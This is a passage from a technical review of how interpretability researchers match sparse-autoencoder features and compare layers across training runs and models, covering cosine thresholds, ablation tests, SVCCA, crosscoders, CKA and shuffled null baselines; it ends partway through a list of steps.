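Paulo and Belrose give examples of paired features that respond to very different text. One feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its partner, at a cosine of 0.10, responds to characters inside longer words. These examples show that a run can miss an interpretable feature. Because Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose weakly matched pairs in which one explanation predicted the feature's activity well and the other badly, the examples can't show how often the meanings of weakly matched features differ.

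A good explanation of a single feature is even weaker evidence. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred across seeds, yet some explanations still scored highly.

### Regions that recur when single directions do not

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the trained GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and differing only in their starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. This rule is looser than the one Paulo and Belrose used because it ignores the encoder. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Using one-to-one matching instead again made almost no difference.

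The features that rarely reappeared were less important to the SAE. The researchers removed four times as many of these unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones.

As a group, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, about 60% of those available compared with 80%. The main directions of the region they occupied in one SAE also accurately described the corresponding regions in other SAEs. The unstable features from different runs seem to occupy the same region but divide it up differently.

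Two SAEs can have no matching features under a cosine threshold of 0.7 even when their features span the same subspace. For example, suppose each SAE describes the same four-dimensional subspace with four directions at right angles. Every direction in one SAE can then have a cosine of either 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though the researchers don't claim that it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

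A shared region is also easier to find than a shared direction. A randomly placed region with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, about 60% of the squared length of any direction. Agreement on a region's few leading directions is therefore more informative than agreement on the whole region.

Whether two runs have found "the same feature" depends on the unit of comparison. A matching region may be enough for someone who wants to know which parts of the activation space a model uses. But someone who wants to change the model by removing one feature needs a particular direction, and needs to know that removing the corresponding feature from another run would have the same effect.

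### Removing a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector at every layer. *Ablating* a feature means subtracting its contribution to these vectors at one layer and then running the remaining layers as usual. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output.

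If δ is the change from removing the original feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the *output error* is

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same held-out images. If the two changes are identical, the error is 0. If removing the match changes nothing, the error is 1. A pair passes when the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the original change. For instance, a match whose removal has exactly the right effect but at half the strength just passes.

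Li chose the pairs in the standard way, by one-to-one matching of decoder directions. Each of three settings had five SAEs. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched each feature to one in each of the other four, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting. The SAEs had 6,144 features in the first two settings and 3,072 in the third.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs |
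|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Random decoder directions, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAEs trained on random data, of 2,560 | not run | 0 | 1 |
| Shuffled matches, of 1,536 (post hoc) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share passing at a bound of 0.1 (post hoc) | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Share passing at a bound of 0.5 (post hoc) | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |

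For the first control, Li looked for matches to the features in SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values during training. For the second, Li used SAEs trained on random data with the same overall pattern of correlations as the real activations. For the last, Li kept the trained SAEs but paired each feature with a different feature's match. Almost no pairs passed in any of the controls, so a pair is very unlikely to pass by chance.

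However, these controls are not very demanding tests of the cosine. They mostly pair features that point in quite different directions, and the SAEs with random decoder directions were also worse at reconstructing the activations. A harder control is a mismatched pair with a high decoder cosine. Li made such pairs by copying each SAE and moving the copy's encoder directions to other features, while leaving every decoder direction in place. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and none passed.

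Li fixed the bound of 0.25, the first two controls and three comparisons before measuring the three settings. The test came out of work on a fourth setting, which Li excluded from these comparisons. The first comparison required matched pairs to pass more often than control pairs by at least 10 percentage points, and all three settings met this requirement. The margin was narrow at layer 6 of DINOv2, where 11.9% of pairs passed, with an interval reaching down to 9.6%.

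Li also checked whether the output test adds anything to a prediction from cosines alone. Li predicted a pass when the decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71, thresholds fitted on the fourth setting. The prediction was wrong for only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. To count as adding something, the output test had to give the same result on two halves of the images more often, by a set margin, than the cosine prediction matched the output test. One setting met this requirement by a single pair, and the result did not repeat on a new set of images. Two cosines with strict enough thresholds are therefore a good substitute for most ablations.

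The proportion of pairs that pass varies widely across the settings, though. Li's intervals show how the result might change with a different sample of features from the same SAEs, but not with newly trained SAEs.

### Why a cosine of 0.7 is too low

After seeing the results, Li looked for a way to predict them at the layer where the ablation happens, without running the rest of the model. The *layer error* applies the same formula to what the two features add to the activations. It depends on the decoder cosine c and two other quantities. The first, ρ, is the cosine between the two features' lists of strengths across all image patches, which is high when the features are active in the same places. The second, r, is the matched feature's overall strength divided by the original feature's.

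Because decoder directions have length 1, the squared size of the original feature's contribution is the sum of its squared strengths. Dividing everything by this sum leaves 1 for the original feature, r² for the match and −2rcρ for the overlap between them:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

If the two features are equally strong overall (r = 1), the error is 2 − 2cρ, which is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.875. If c and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the error is 0.38, so the pair fails. If c and ρ are equal, both must be at least about 0.94 for the pair to pass. Even with a perfect decoder cosine (c = 1), the pair fails if ρ is below 0.875.

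Other values of r help very little. For a given cρ, the error is smallest when r equals cρ, where it is 1 − (cρ)². This is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least about 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active in the same places. By this standard, the 0.7 rule accepts many pairs that are too different to replace each other.

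The output test produced the same result. In all three settings, every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 still failed.

Predicting a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25 gave 23 to 34 wrong answers per setting, fewer than the cosine prediction. Li devised this rule after the fact, so its performance on new material matters more. It again made fewer errors than the cosine prediction on new images and on a second sample of features, although the SAEs were the same.

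The later layers can still change the outcome. For one pair, the layer error was 0.178 but the output error was 0.451, and this disagreement persisted on a third set of images that had not been used to find it. A researcher who relied on the layer error would have accepted a match that changes the output differently. At layer 6, the output test takes about a second per pair and the layer error takes about a hundredth of a second, so Li suggests using the layer error to screen pairs and the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

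### What still depends on the cosine

The ablation is a much better check than repeating the cosine comparison, but it still tests only pairs chosen by cosine similarity. A pair might fail only because the matching overlooked a better partner. In the fourth setting, Li also searched, without using the decoder matching, for the single feature whose contribution to the activations came closest to that of the original. The same proportion passed as for the cosine matches, 40.5%, which is fairly direct evidence against this explanation.

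Combining features did not help much either. Replacing the single match with up to eight features left the number of passes at layer 6 of DINOv2 at 304, and using a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE raised it to 345. Choosing the wrong candidate by cosine similarity therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

The bound of 0.25 is a choice, and fixing it in advance only prevents an analyst from adjusting it to get a better result. At layer 6, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubles the share that passes, though the order of the three settings stays the same.

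Whether the formula counts two features as the same also depends on which one is treated as the original. If removing the match has half the effect of removing the original, the error is 0.25 and the pair passes. If the two features swap roles, the difference is as large as the effect of removing the new original, so the error is 1 and the pair fails. This asymmetry is reasonable when the goal is to replace one feature with another, but an ordinary judgement that two things are the same doesn't depend on their order.

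Li had also planned to check whether features that pass the output test keep their meaning, using outlines of objects that people had drawn on the images. These outlines are more independent than written explanations because they do not come from the SAEs or a language model. A feature got a name if one type of object covered at least half of its activity. More than nine in ten features got no name, so Li could not make the planned comparison. Among the few pairs in which both features had names, the names agreed for all 201 that passed the output test and for 29 of the 30 that failed. Thirty pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that two features can respond to the same kind of object and still affect the model differently.

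## Features matched between different models

Two SAEs trained on the same model reconstruct the same activations, so an analyst can compare their decoder directions directly. This does not work for two different models. Their directions may have different numbers of entries, since activations have 768 entries in Pythia 160M and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Even if the two models had the same width, the fifth entry in one would not correspond to the fifth entry in the other. If someone rotated all the activations of one model and adjusted its later layers to undo the rotation, the model would behave as before, but the cosines between its feature directions and the other model's would change.

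Analysts pair features from two models by running the same text through both and correlating the features' activations across tokens. This works even when the models have different widths.

The method is older than SAEs. Yixuan Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used it to match single neurons in image-recognition networks that started from different random weights. They tried one-to-one matching and also allowed several neurons to match the same one. Only some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks.

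In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic compared SAE features from two small language models with one layer each. They correlated the features' activity and also compared their effects on the output. In models this small, a feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next word by a roughly fixed amount per unit of activity, so an analyst can correlate two features' lists of these amounts. The two measures can disagree. For example, two features might both be active inside quotation marks, but one makes a closing mark more likely and the other a verb. If the analyst has paired the features by activity alone, their effects on the output provide an independent test of the match.

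### Pairing by activity and scoring by direction

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also used a second measure, but theirs applies to whole sets of features. They suspected that the features of two models might be arranged similarly even if the individual features differ. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity was most highly correlated with it. They then put each model's decoder directions into a table, with paired features in the same row, and measured how similar the two tables were.

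Their main measure was *singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). It first reduces each table to the few directions along which its features vary most. It then finds a weighted mix of the remaining columns in each table, with the weights set so that the two mixes correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It can repeat this with further mixes that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations. Rotating a table doesn't change the score, because SVCCA fits the weights to the tables, but reordering the rows of one table does, so the score depends on how the rows are paired.

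Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of the larger Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 when features were paired at random. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which measures the distance between every two features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances, gave a much lower score of 0.195. The RSA score for random pairing was only 0.0004. Middle layers usually had the highest scores, and the first layers were no more similar than chance.

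The pairing did not use the decoder directions, and features that fire together need not have similarly arranged directions. The directions for Monday and Tuesday could be close together in one model and far apart in the other. The matching therefore does not guarantee a high SVCCA score. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average activity correlation of about 0.6 could score only 0.03.

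This independence also makes random pairing a fairer baseline for SVCCA than for the activity correlations. Searching for the best partner inflates those correlations. But if the directions in the two models were unrelated, partners chosen by activity would score about the same on SVCCA as partners chosen at random.

The two measures still have a common source. Both models learned from similar text, and features for words that occur in similar contexts may have similar directions in any model. To test how much of the similarity comes from the text alone, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from Pythia 70M with SAEs from a copy whose weights were random, apart from the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The scores were very low. The control would be more convincing with better SAEs, because the researchers trained these on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public ones,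 and SAEs of this quality sometimes scored near zero even between trained models.

### What a high SVCCA score covers

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features whose strongest tokens belonged to one topic. The table shows their SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M. The last column gives the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of the same length, about 0.8 divided by the square root of that length.

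| Topic | Pairs | Score, paired by activity | Score, paired at random | One chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The scores are well above those for random pairing. But the last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that SVCCA compared only about one direction from each model. With five directions from each, the fitting would have had much more freedom, and 24 randomly paired features would have scored around 0.4. The scores of 0.5 to 0.83 may therefore show only that the paired features line up along one main direction. RSA uses the distances between all the features, and its scores for these six groups range from 0.09 to 0.46. A group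 of 32 features for the names of months scored 0.76 on RSA, so a few groups may match more fully.

The scores also describe only the pairs that passed several filters. Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which a feature responded strongly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. They kept a pair only if the two features shared at least one word among their five strongest tokens and had an activity correlation of at least 0.1. They also dropped pairings in which several features shared a partner. In most comparisons, between 10% and 30% of the pairs remained. The score of 0.70 for the Gemma models therefore describes a minority of features, already selected for having similar top tokens and correlated activity.

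Two SAEs trained from different seeds on a one-layer model, itself trained on children's stories, show the effect of the punctuation filter. Without the filter, their SVCCA score was 0.73. Removing features that responded to full stops and padding raised it to 0.94. In a control, removing features that responded to seven randomly chosen tokens instead left the score at 0.73. The rise therefore came from the kind of feature removed, not from having fewer features.

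Lan and colleagues think that activity matching fails for such features. A feature that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may carry information about names, while one that fires on the mark in "that cat ate!" may carry information about food. This explanation is reasonable, but they adopted the filter after noticing that these pairs lowered the scores. The 0.73 score is therefore the better measure of how similar the two SAEs are as a whole, while 0.94 describes the part where the matching probably works.

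Because both SAEs came from the same model, the researchers could also pair features by decoder cosine. This gave an SVCCA score of 0.92, but it used the decoder directions both to choose the pairs and to score them. Pairing by activity did about as well without that circularity.

A good result for one pair of seeds does not carry over to every model. The researchers trained two of their own SAEs on Pythia 70M from different seeds, and the average score between the same layers was 0.376. This is lower than the 0.70 between two different Gemma models, so the quality of the SAEs can matter more than whether the models are the same.

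### One correlation for pairing and scoring

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used activity both to choose pairs of features and to score them. They compared Pythia 160M, a transformer like most current language models, with Mamba, a similarly sized model with a different design. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer and ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the most correlated feature across Mamba's 24 layers and reported that correlation. The average was 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with their match.

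With 589,824 candidates and a million tokens, the earlier formula puts the highest correlation expected by chance at only about 0.005. That estimate is too low for features that almost never fire. Suppose every feature were active on just 3 of the million tokens, equally strongly each time. Two features that shared one of these tokens would have a correlation of about 0.33, and each feature would share a token with about five of the candidates by chance. Chance cannot explain an average correlation of 0.74 for features that fire reasonably often, but a moderate correlation between two very rare features is little evidence that they are the same.

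Wang and colleagues made three further comparisons for context. Between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from another seed, the average was 0.76. Between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia, it was 0.81. Single neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity. Since all the SAE comparisons used the same kind of search, the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores. Changing only the SAE seed lowers the average from 1 to 0.81, and changing the model's design as well as its seed lowers it by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed alone.

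The neuron comparison helps show that SAE features are better units for this purpose. But it changes the units without removing the correspondence between the models, so it is not a null baseline.

The best-matched pairs were also mostly very simple. Features with correlations close to 1 typically fired on a single token, such as a particular word ending or punctuation mark. Both models receive the same tokens, so each could have such a feature without using it in a similar way. Lan and colleagues cite research in which SAEs found single-token features even in transformers with random weights.

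Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features, the more complex ones tended to have lower correlations. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore favour the simplest and least interesting matches.

Features in Pythia most often matched features at about the same relative depth in Mamba, for example layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers with layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The search ignored depth, so the procedure did not favour this pattern, and the result depends less on the matching criterion than the others do.

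### Shuffling the data and matching again

A null baseline for a matched score needs to include the search. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, built one for a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They were matching features from different summaries of the same posts, not from two language models, but the same steps would work for two models:

1. Compute the cosine between the activity of every feature in summary A and every feature in summary B, across all the posts.
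2. Shuffle the strengths of each feature in B among the posts. Each feature keeps the same strengths, but they no longer belong to the right posts.
3. Compute all the cosines again, run the Hungarian algorithm on them, and record the cosines of the matched pairs. Repeat this for many shuffles.
4. Set a threshold that only a chosen small proportion of the recorded cosines exceed.
5. Return to the original data and link every pair of features whose cosine reaches the threshold.

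Dai and colleagues allowed a feature to have more than one link. They called a feature in A and a feature in B a match if each was linked only to the other. If a feature in A was linked to several features in B, they called it a split, and if several features in A were linked to one in B, they called it a merge. Features without links stayed unmatched. When several features on each side were linked together, they used the Hungarian algorithm to choose the main pairs and classed the other links as splits or merges. They also removed splits and merges in which both features had stronger links elsewhere.

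One study compared the 128 features of an SAE with 128 groups of posts produced by *k-means* clustering. Of the SAE features, 83 had a single match, 39 were part of a split or merge, and 6 had no counterpart. In the comparison with principal component analysis, the counts were 76, 42 and 10. Forcing every feature into a one-to-one pair would have hidden the splits, merges and unmatched features.

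Shuffling also accounts for the chance cosine being above zero when strengths are never negative. If two unrelated features are either on or off, and are on for fractions p and q of the posts, their expected cosine is √(pq). This is 0.01 for two features that are each on for 1% of posts, and 0.25 for two that are each on for 25%. Shuffling preserves how often each feature is on, so the baseline includes this effect. But a single threshold for all pairs is too strict for rare features and too lenient for common ones.

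The baseline also tests only whether two features are related at all. In the same study, a language model labelled 2,253 posts as being about using ChatGPT for therapy and 2,926 as being about feeling attached to it. It gave both labels to 364 of the 137,154 posts, compared with about 48 expected by chance. This overlap is far too large to be luck, yet Dai and colleagues argue convincingly that the topics are distinct, since most posts about one are not about the other and the two groups use different vocabulary. Similarly, two features whose cosine is above the shuffled baseline are related but may not be the same.

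In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched single neurons between models and compared the number of matches with two null baselines. They counted a pair only if each neuron was the other's nearest neighbour by activity correlation. To compare language models that divide text into tokens differently, they combined activations over stretches of text that begin and end where both models have a token boundary. The number of matches grew more slowly than the number of neurons, N, roughly in proportion to N raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7.

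This rule has no minimum correlation, so some pairs will always pass. If all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would belong to a mutual pair. Dravid and colleagues therefore had to check how many matches their procedure finds in unrelated data. When they shuffled the text positions of one model and matched again, they found only about 20 to 100 matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with model size. This is far below half of the neurons, probably because a few neurons with extreme activations were the nearest neighbours of many others. Untrained networks also gave few matches and no trend. Both results are good evidence that the matching procedure doesn't itself produce the growth in matches.

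### Greedy and one-to-one matching

*Greedy* matching is another name for the nearest-neighbour rule, which lets several features share a partner. To see how this can differ from one-to-one matching, suppose model A has two similar features and model B has one close counterpart and one unrelated feature. The cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching pairs both A features with B1 and gives an average of 0.85, although B2 has no good match. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. The average of 0.55 reflects the missing counterpart, but A1 now scores only 0.3 even though it is nearly identical to B1.

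For SAEs trained on the same model, earlier studies found that this choice made almost no difference. It can matter more between models. When Lan and colleagues compared layer 3 of Pythia 70M with layer 1 of Pythia 160M, 26,578 pairs passed the punctuation filter, but only 5,853 remained after the researchers removed pairings with shared partners. Removing these pairings usually changed the SVCCA score only slightly, but for layer 2 of the smaller model and layer 3 of the larger one, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.35.

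In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of non-negative strengths, one for each of the same 22,248 photographs. For every two models, they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching of dimensions with the highest total squared cosine. They chose one-to-one matching so that several dimensions of one model could not be matched to the same dimension of another. A dimension's *universality* is its average squared cosine with the dimensions matched to it in the other 161 models, adjusted for chance.

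The adjustment again uses shuffling, this time of the photographs in the other model, so that broadly active dimensions do not look more universal than they are. After the correction, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means the dimension recurs reliably across the models.

The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Separate runs of the procedure on the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, which sets the practical maximum, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

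The researchers then showed people the photographs on which a dimension was strongest and asked what the photographs had in common. People could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions but in only 4% of the most universal ones. These judgements played no part in the matching, so they are an independent sign that the score measures something meaningful. But universality had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much a dimension contributed to reconstructing the model's similarities between photographs, so the score does not measure a dimension's importance to the model.

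### Features trained on two models at once

The methods so far find features in each model separately and then pair them. A *crosscoder* instead learns a single set of features from both models, so they don't need pairing. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

For each token, the crosscoder reads the activations x of model A and y of model B, and computes one strength fᵢ for each feature i. The feature has two decoder directions, aᵢ for model A and bᵢ for model B. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

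x̂ = Σ fᵢaᵢ and ŷ = Σ fᵢbᵢ

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

The last term is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations that use few features. After training, the researcher compares the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions, aᵢ and bᵢ. The feature counts as shared if the lengths are similar, as exclusive to model A if bᵢ is close to zero, and as exclusive to model B if aᵢ is close to zero.

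A crosscoder computes a single strength for each shared feature and uses it for both models. The feature is therefore equally strong in both by design, which can't be evidence that the models are alike. That evidence has to come from how well the feature reconstructs each model's activations, or from a test that wasn't part of the crosscoder's training.

*Universal SAEs*, introduced by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues in 2025, constrain the features more strictly. At each training step, the network reads one model's activations and must reconstruct every model's activations from them. A feature therefore can't depend on information available only when the models are read together. Training still rewards features that correspond across models, but a researcher can compute a feature's strengths from each model separately and check on new data whether they agree.

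### False exclusives

A crosscoder can label a feature as exclusive to one model even when the other model also represents the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the sparsity penalty. They compared the base and chat-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B. Features exclusive to the chat model would show what the extra training had added.

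One reason a crosscoder can wrongly mark a shared concept as exclusive to one model is that its penalty shortens every decoder vector. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to model A and one of length 0.2 to model B, the feature's strength is 1 whenever the concept is present, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. For model A, the decoder length a that minimises (1 − a)² + 0.5a is 0.75. For model B, (0.2 − b)² + 0.5b is smallest at b = 0, so the crosscoder marks the concept as exclusive to A even though both models contain it.

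The other cause is that the penalty is no lower for one shared feature than for two exclusive ones. A shared feature with strength f incurs a penalty of λf(‖a‖ + ‖b‖). Two features with the same strength, one for each model, incur λf‖a‖ plus λf‖b‖, which is the same amount. The crosscoder can therefore represent one common concept as two apparent differences between the models.

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues used the activity of each supposedly exclusive feature to calculate how much of its direction they should add to best explain the other model's activations. For a truly exclusive feature, this amount should be close to zero. The check still uses the crosscoder's features, but it has no sparsity penalty that could push the amount to zero. It showed that many features that looked exclusive to the chat model were not.

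Another crosscoder limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strength. This removes the pressure to shorten directions. It also discourages duplicates, because two exclusive features use two of the available places, while a shared feature uses only one. This crosscoder had far fewer features that falsely appeared exclusive to one model.

With two unrelated models, the opposite problem can arise: a crosscoder may merge concepts that differ between the models, because sharing a feature leaves room for others. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, try to prevent this with *dedicated-feature crosscoders*. Before training, they reserve some features for model A and some for model B, and let the models share the rest. A feature reserved for A has no decoder direction for B.

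Reserving features for each model lets the crosscoder represent real differences, but it also decides in advance which features are labelled exclusive. A feature reserved for model A would count as exclusive even if model B represented the same concept, perhaps through one of its own reserved features. In either crosscoder design, an exclusive label alone does not establish that the other model lacks the concept.

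### Tests outside the training objective

Minder and colleagues tested whether their chat features explain differences in behaviour. They took the base model's activations at one layer, added what the selected features contribute in the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how close the resulting predictions were to those of the unmodified chat model. If a feature represents something that chat training added, including it should bring the predictions closer. This test is much more independent than comparing the lengths of the decoder directions, because the crosscoder was trained to reconstruct activations without using these predictions.

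Jiralerspong and Bricken used *steering*, adding a feature's direction to a model's activations or subtracting it from them as the model generates text. In one of the Chinese Qwen models, they found a feature associated with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it changed how the model answered politically sensitive questions. Like the ablation test for features from two training runs, this test takes its evidence from the model's behaviour rather than from the measure that selected the feature.

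The claim that a feature is exclusive to one model has two parts, that its direction affects that model and that the other model lacks an equivalent direction. Steering the first model tests only the first part. To test the second, a researcher could train a simple classifier to detect the concept in the other model's activations, then steer that model with the direction the classifier finds.

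## Whole layers compared through their best match

When two models process the same 1,000 sentences, the first row of each activation table belongs to the first sentence, so the inputs are already paired, unlike the features. An analyst can therefore compare two layers without pairing features, by checking whether inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. But the analyst still has to choose which two layers to compare, and searching for the best-matching pair reintroduces selection inflation.

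### Two scores that need no paired features

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two tables of activations, X and Y, after subtracting each column's average. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for every neuron of the first layer combined with every neuron of the second, and each entry measures how the two neurons vary together across the inputs. There is an equivalent way to calculate the score. For each layer, list the inner products (sums of products of matching entries) between the activations of every two inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two lists.

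CKA scores two layers from 0 to 1, and the layers can have different widths. Reordering the neurons, rotating a whole table or multiplying it by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching the activations more in one direction than in others changes it.

The *mutual nearest neighbours* score uses less information. For each input i, the analyst finds the k inputs closest to it in the first layer, N_X(i), and the k closest in the second, N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

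score = (1/n) × Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If k is 10 and two of an input's neighbours are the same in both sets, that input contributes 0.2. Changing the distances between inputs does not affect the score as long as each input keeps the same set of neighbours. Despite its name, the score does not require two inputs to be each other's nearest neighbours, whereas the rule for matching neurons did require a mutual match.

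### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph and its caption each record part of the same scene, so image models and text models should become more alike as they get larger and learn more tasks. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real objects on a cave wall.

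Their first evidence came from comparing 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs and k = 10. Models that did well on many image tasks were more similar to one another than models that did badly were. However, 60 of the 78 were networks of two standard designs trained on a wide variety of real and artificial images. Competence therefore probably varied with training data, and either could explain part of the pattern.

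The more surprising evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, and again used mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to agree with those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

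They didn't know in advance which layers should correspond, so they compared all the layers of the two models and reported the highest score. They also represented each caption by the average over its tokens, after finding no strong signal in the last token alone. With a related measure, smaller neighbourhoods gave a clearer trend than larger ones. It is sensible to learn these things from an experiment, but choosing the settings that show the most agreement raises the reported agreement.

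### How width raises the score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines two reasons larger models can appear more similar without being so. The first is width, the number of neurons in a layer.

Suppose X and Y contain unrelated random numbers, with n inputs and d neurons each. A neuron in X and a neuron in Y will still correlate slightly by chance, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. CKA squares these chance relationships, so they add up instead of cancelling out. With the data scaled to unit variance, each square averages 1/(n − 1), and the numerator sums d² of them, giving about d²/n. The denominator is about d, so the score expected by chance is about d/n.

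This approximation works when the number of inputs, n, is much larger than the number of neurons, d. A fuller calculation for random numbers gives a chance score of d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for layers of width 1,024 and 0.8 for width 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like narrower layers and have a lower chance score. An analyst has to measure that score for the models being compared.

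Width also inflates CKA when the layers are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a fixed true similarity below 1, the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same. This happens because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Each input then resembles only itself in both layers, so the two lists of inner products become almost identical.

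Mutual nearest neighbours avoids most of this. If the layers are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one layer has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the layers' width. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found is about 16 times the chance score for a single pair of layers.

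### How depth raises the best score

The second effect comes from searching the layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two models with 48 layers each have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that if M is the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of its spread, the expected highest score is at most

μ + Cσ√(ln M)

where C is a constant. This is the same square root of a logarithm that appeared in the formula for the best of many random directions. It is 2.23 for 144 pairs and 2.78 for 2,304, so a search over 16 times as many pairs raises the limit on the inflation by only about a quarter. The result doesn't assume that the pairs are independent. Neighbouring layers of a model are usually alike, so the real search has fewer distinct candidates than M suggests.

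Whether the inflation matters depends on σ. For mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, a rough calculation that treats the inputs as independent gives a σ of about 0.001. Searching 2,304 pairs would then raise the chance score from about 0.010 to about 0.013, far too little to explain 0.16. CKA starts from a much higher chance score, and a deeper model gives more chance scores to choose from. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so the two effects together can make similarity rise with size.

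### Repeating the search on shuffled data

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose is to run the whole analysis on data with no real correspondence, as in the shuffled baseline for paired features. For a language model and a vision model, the steps are:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest score.
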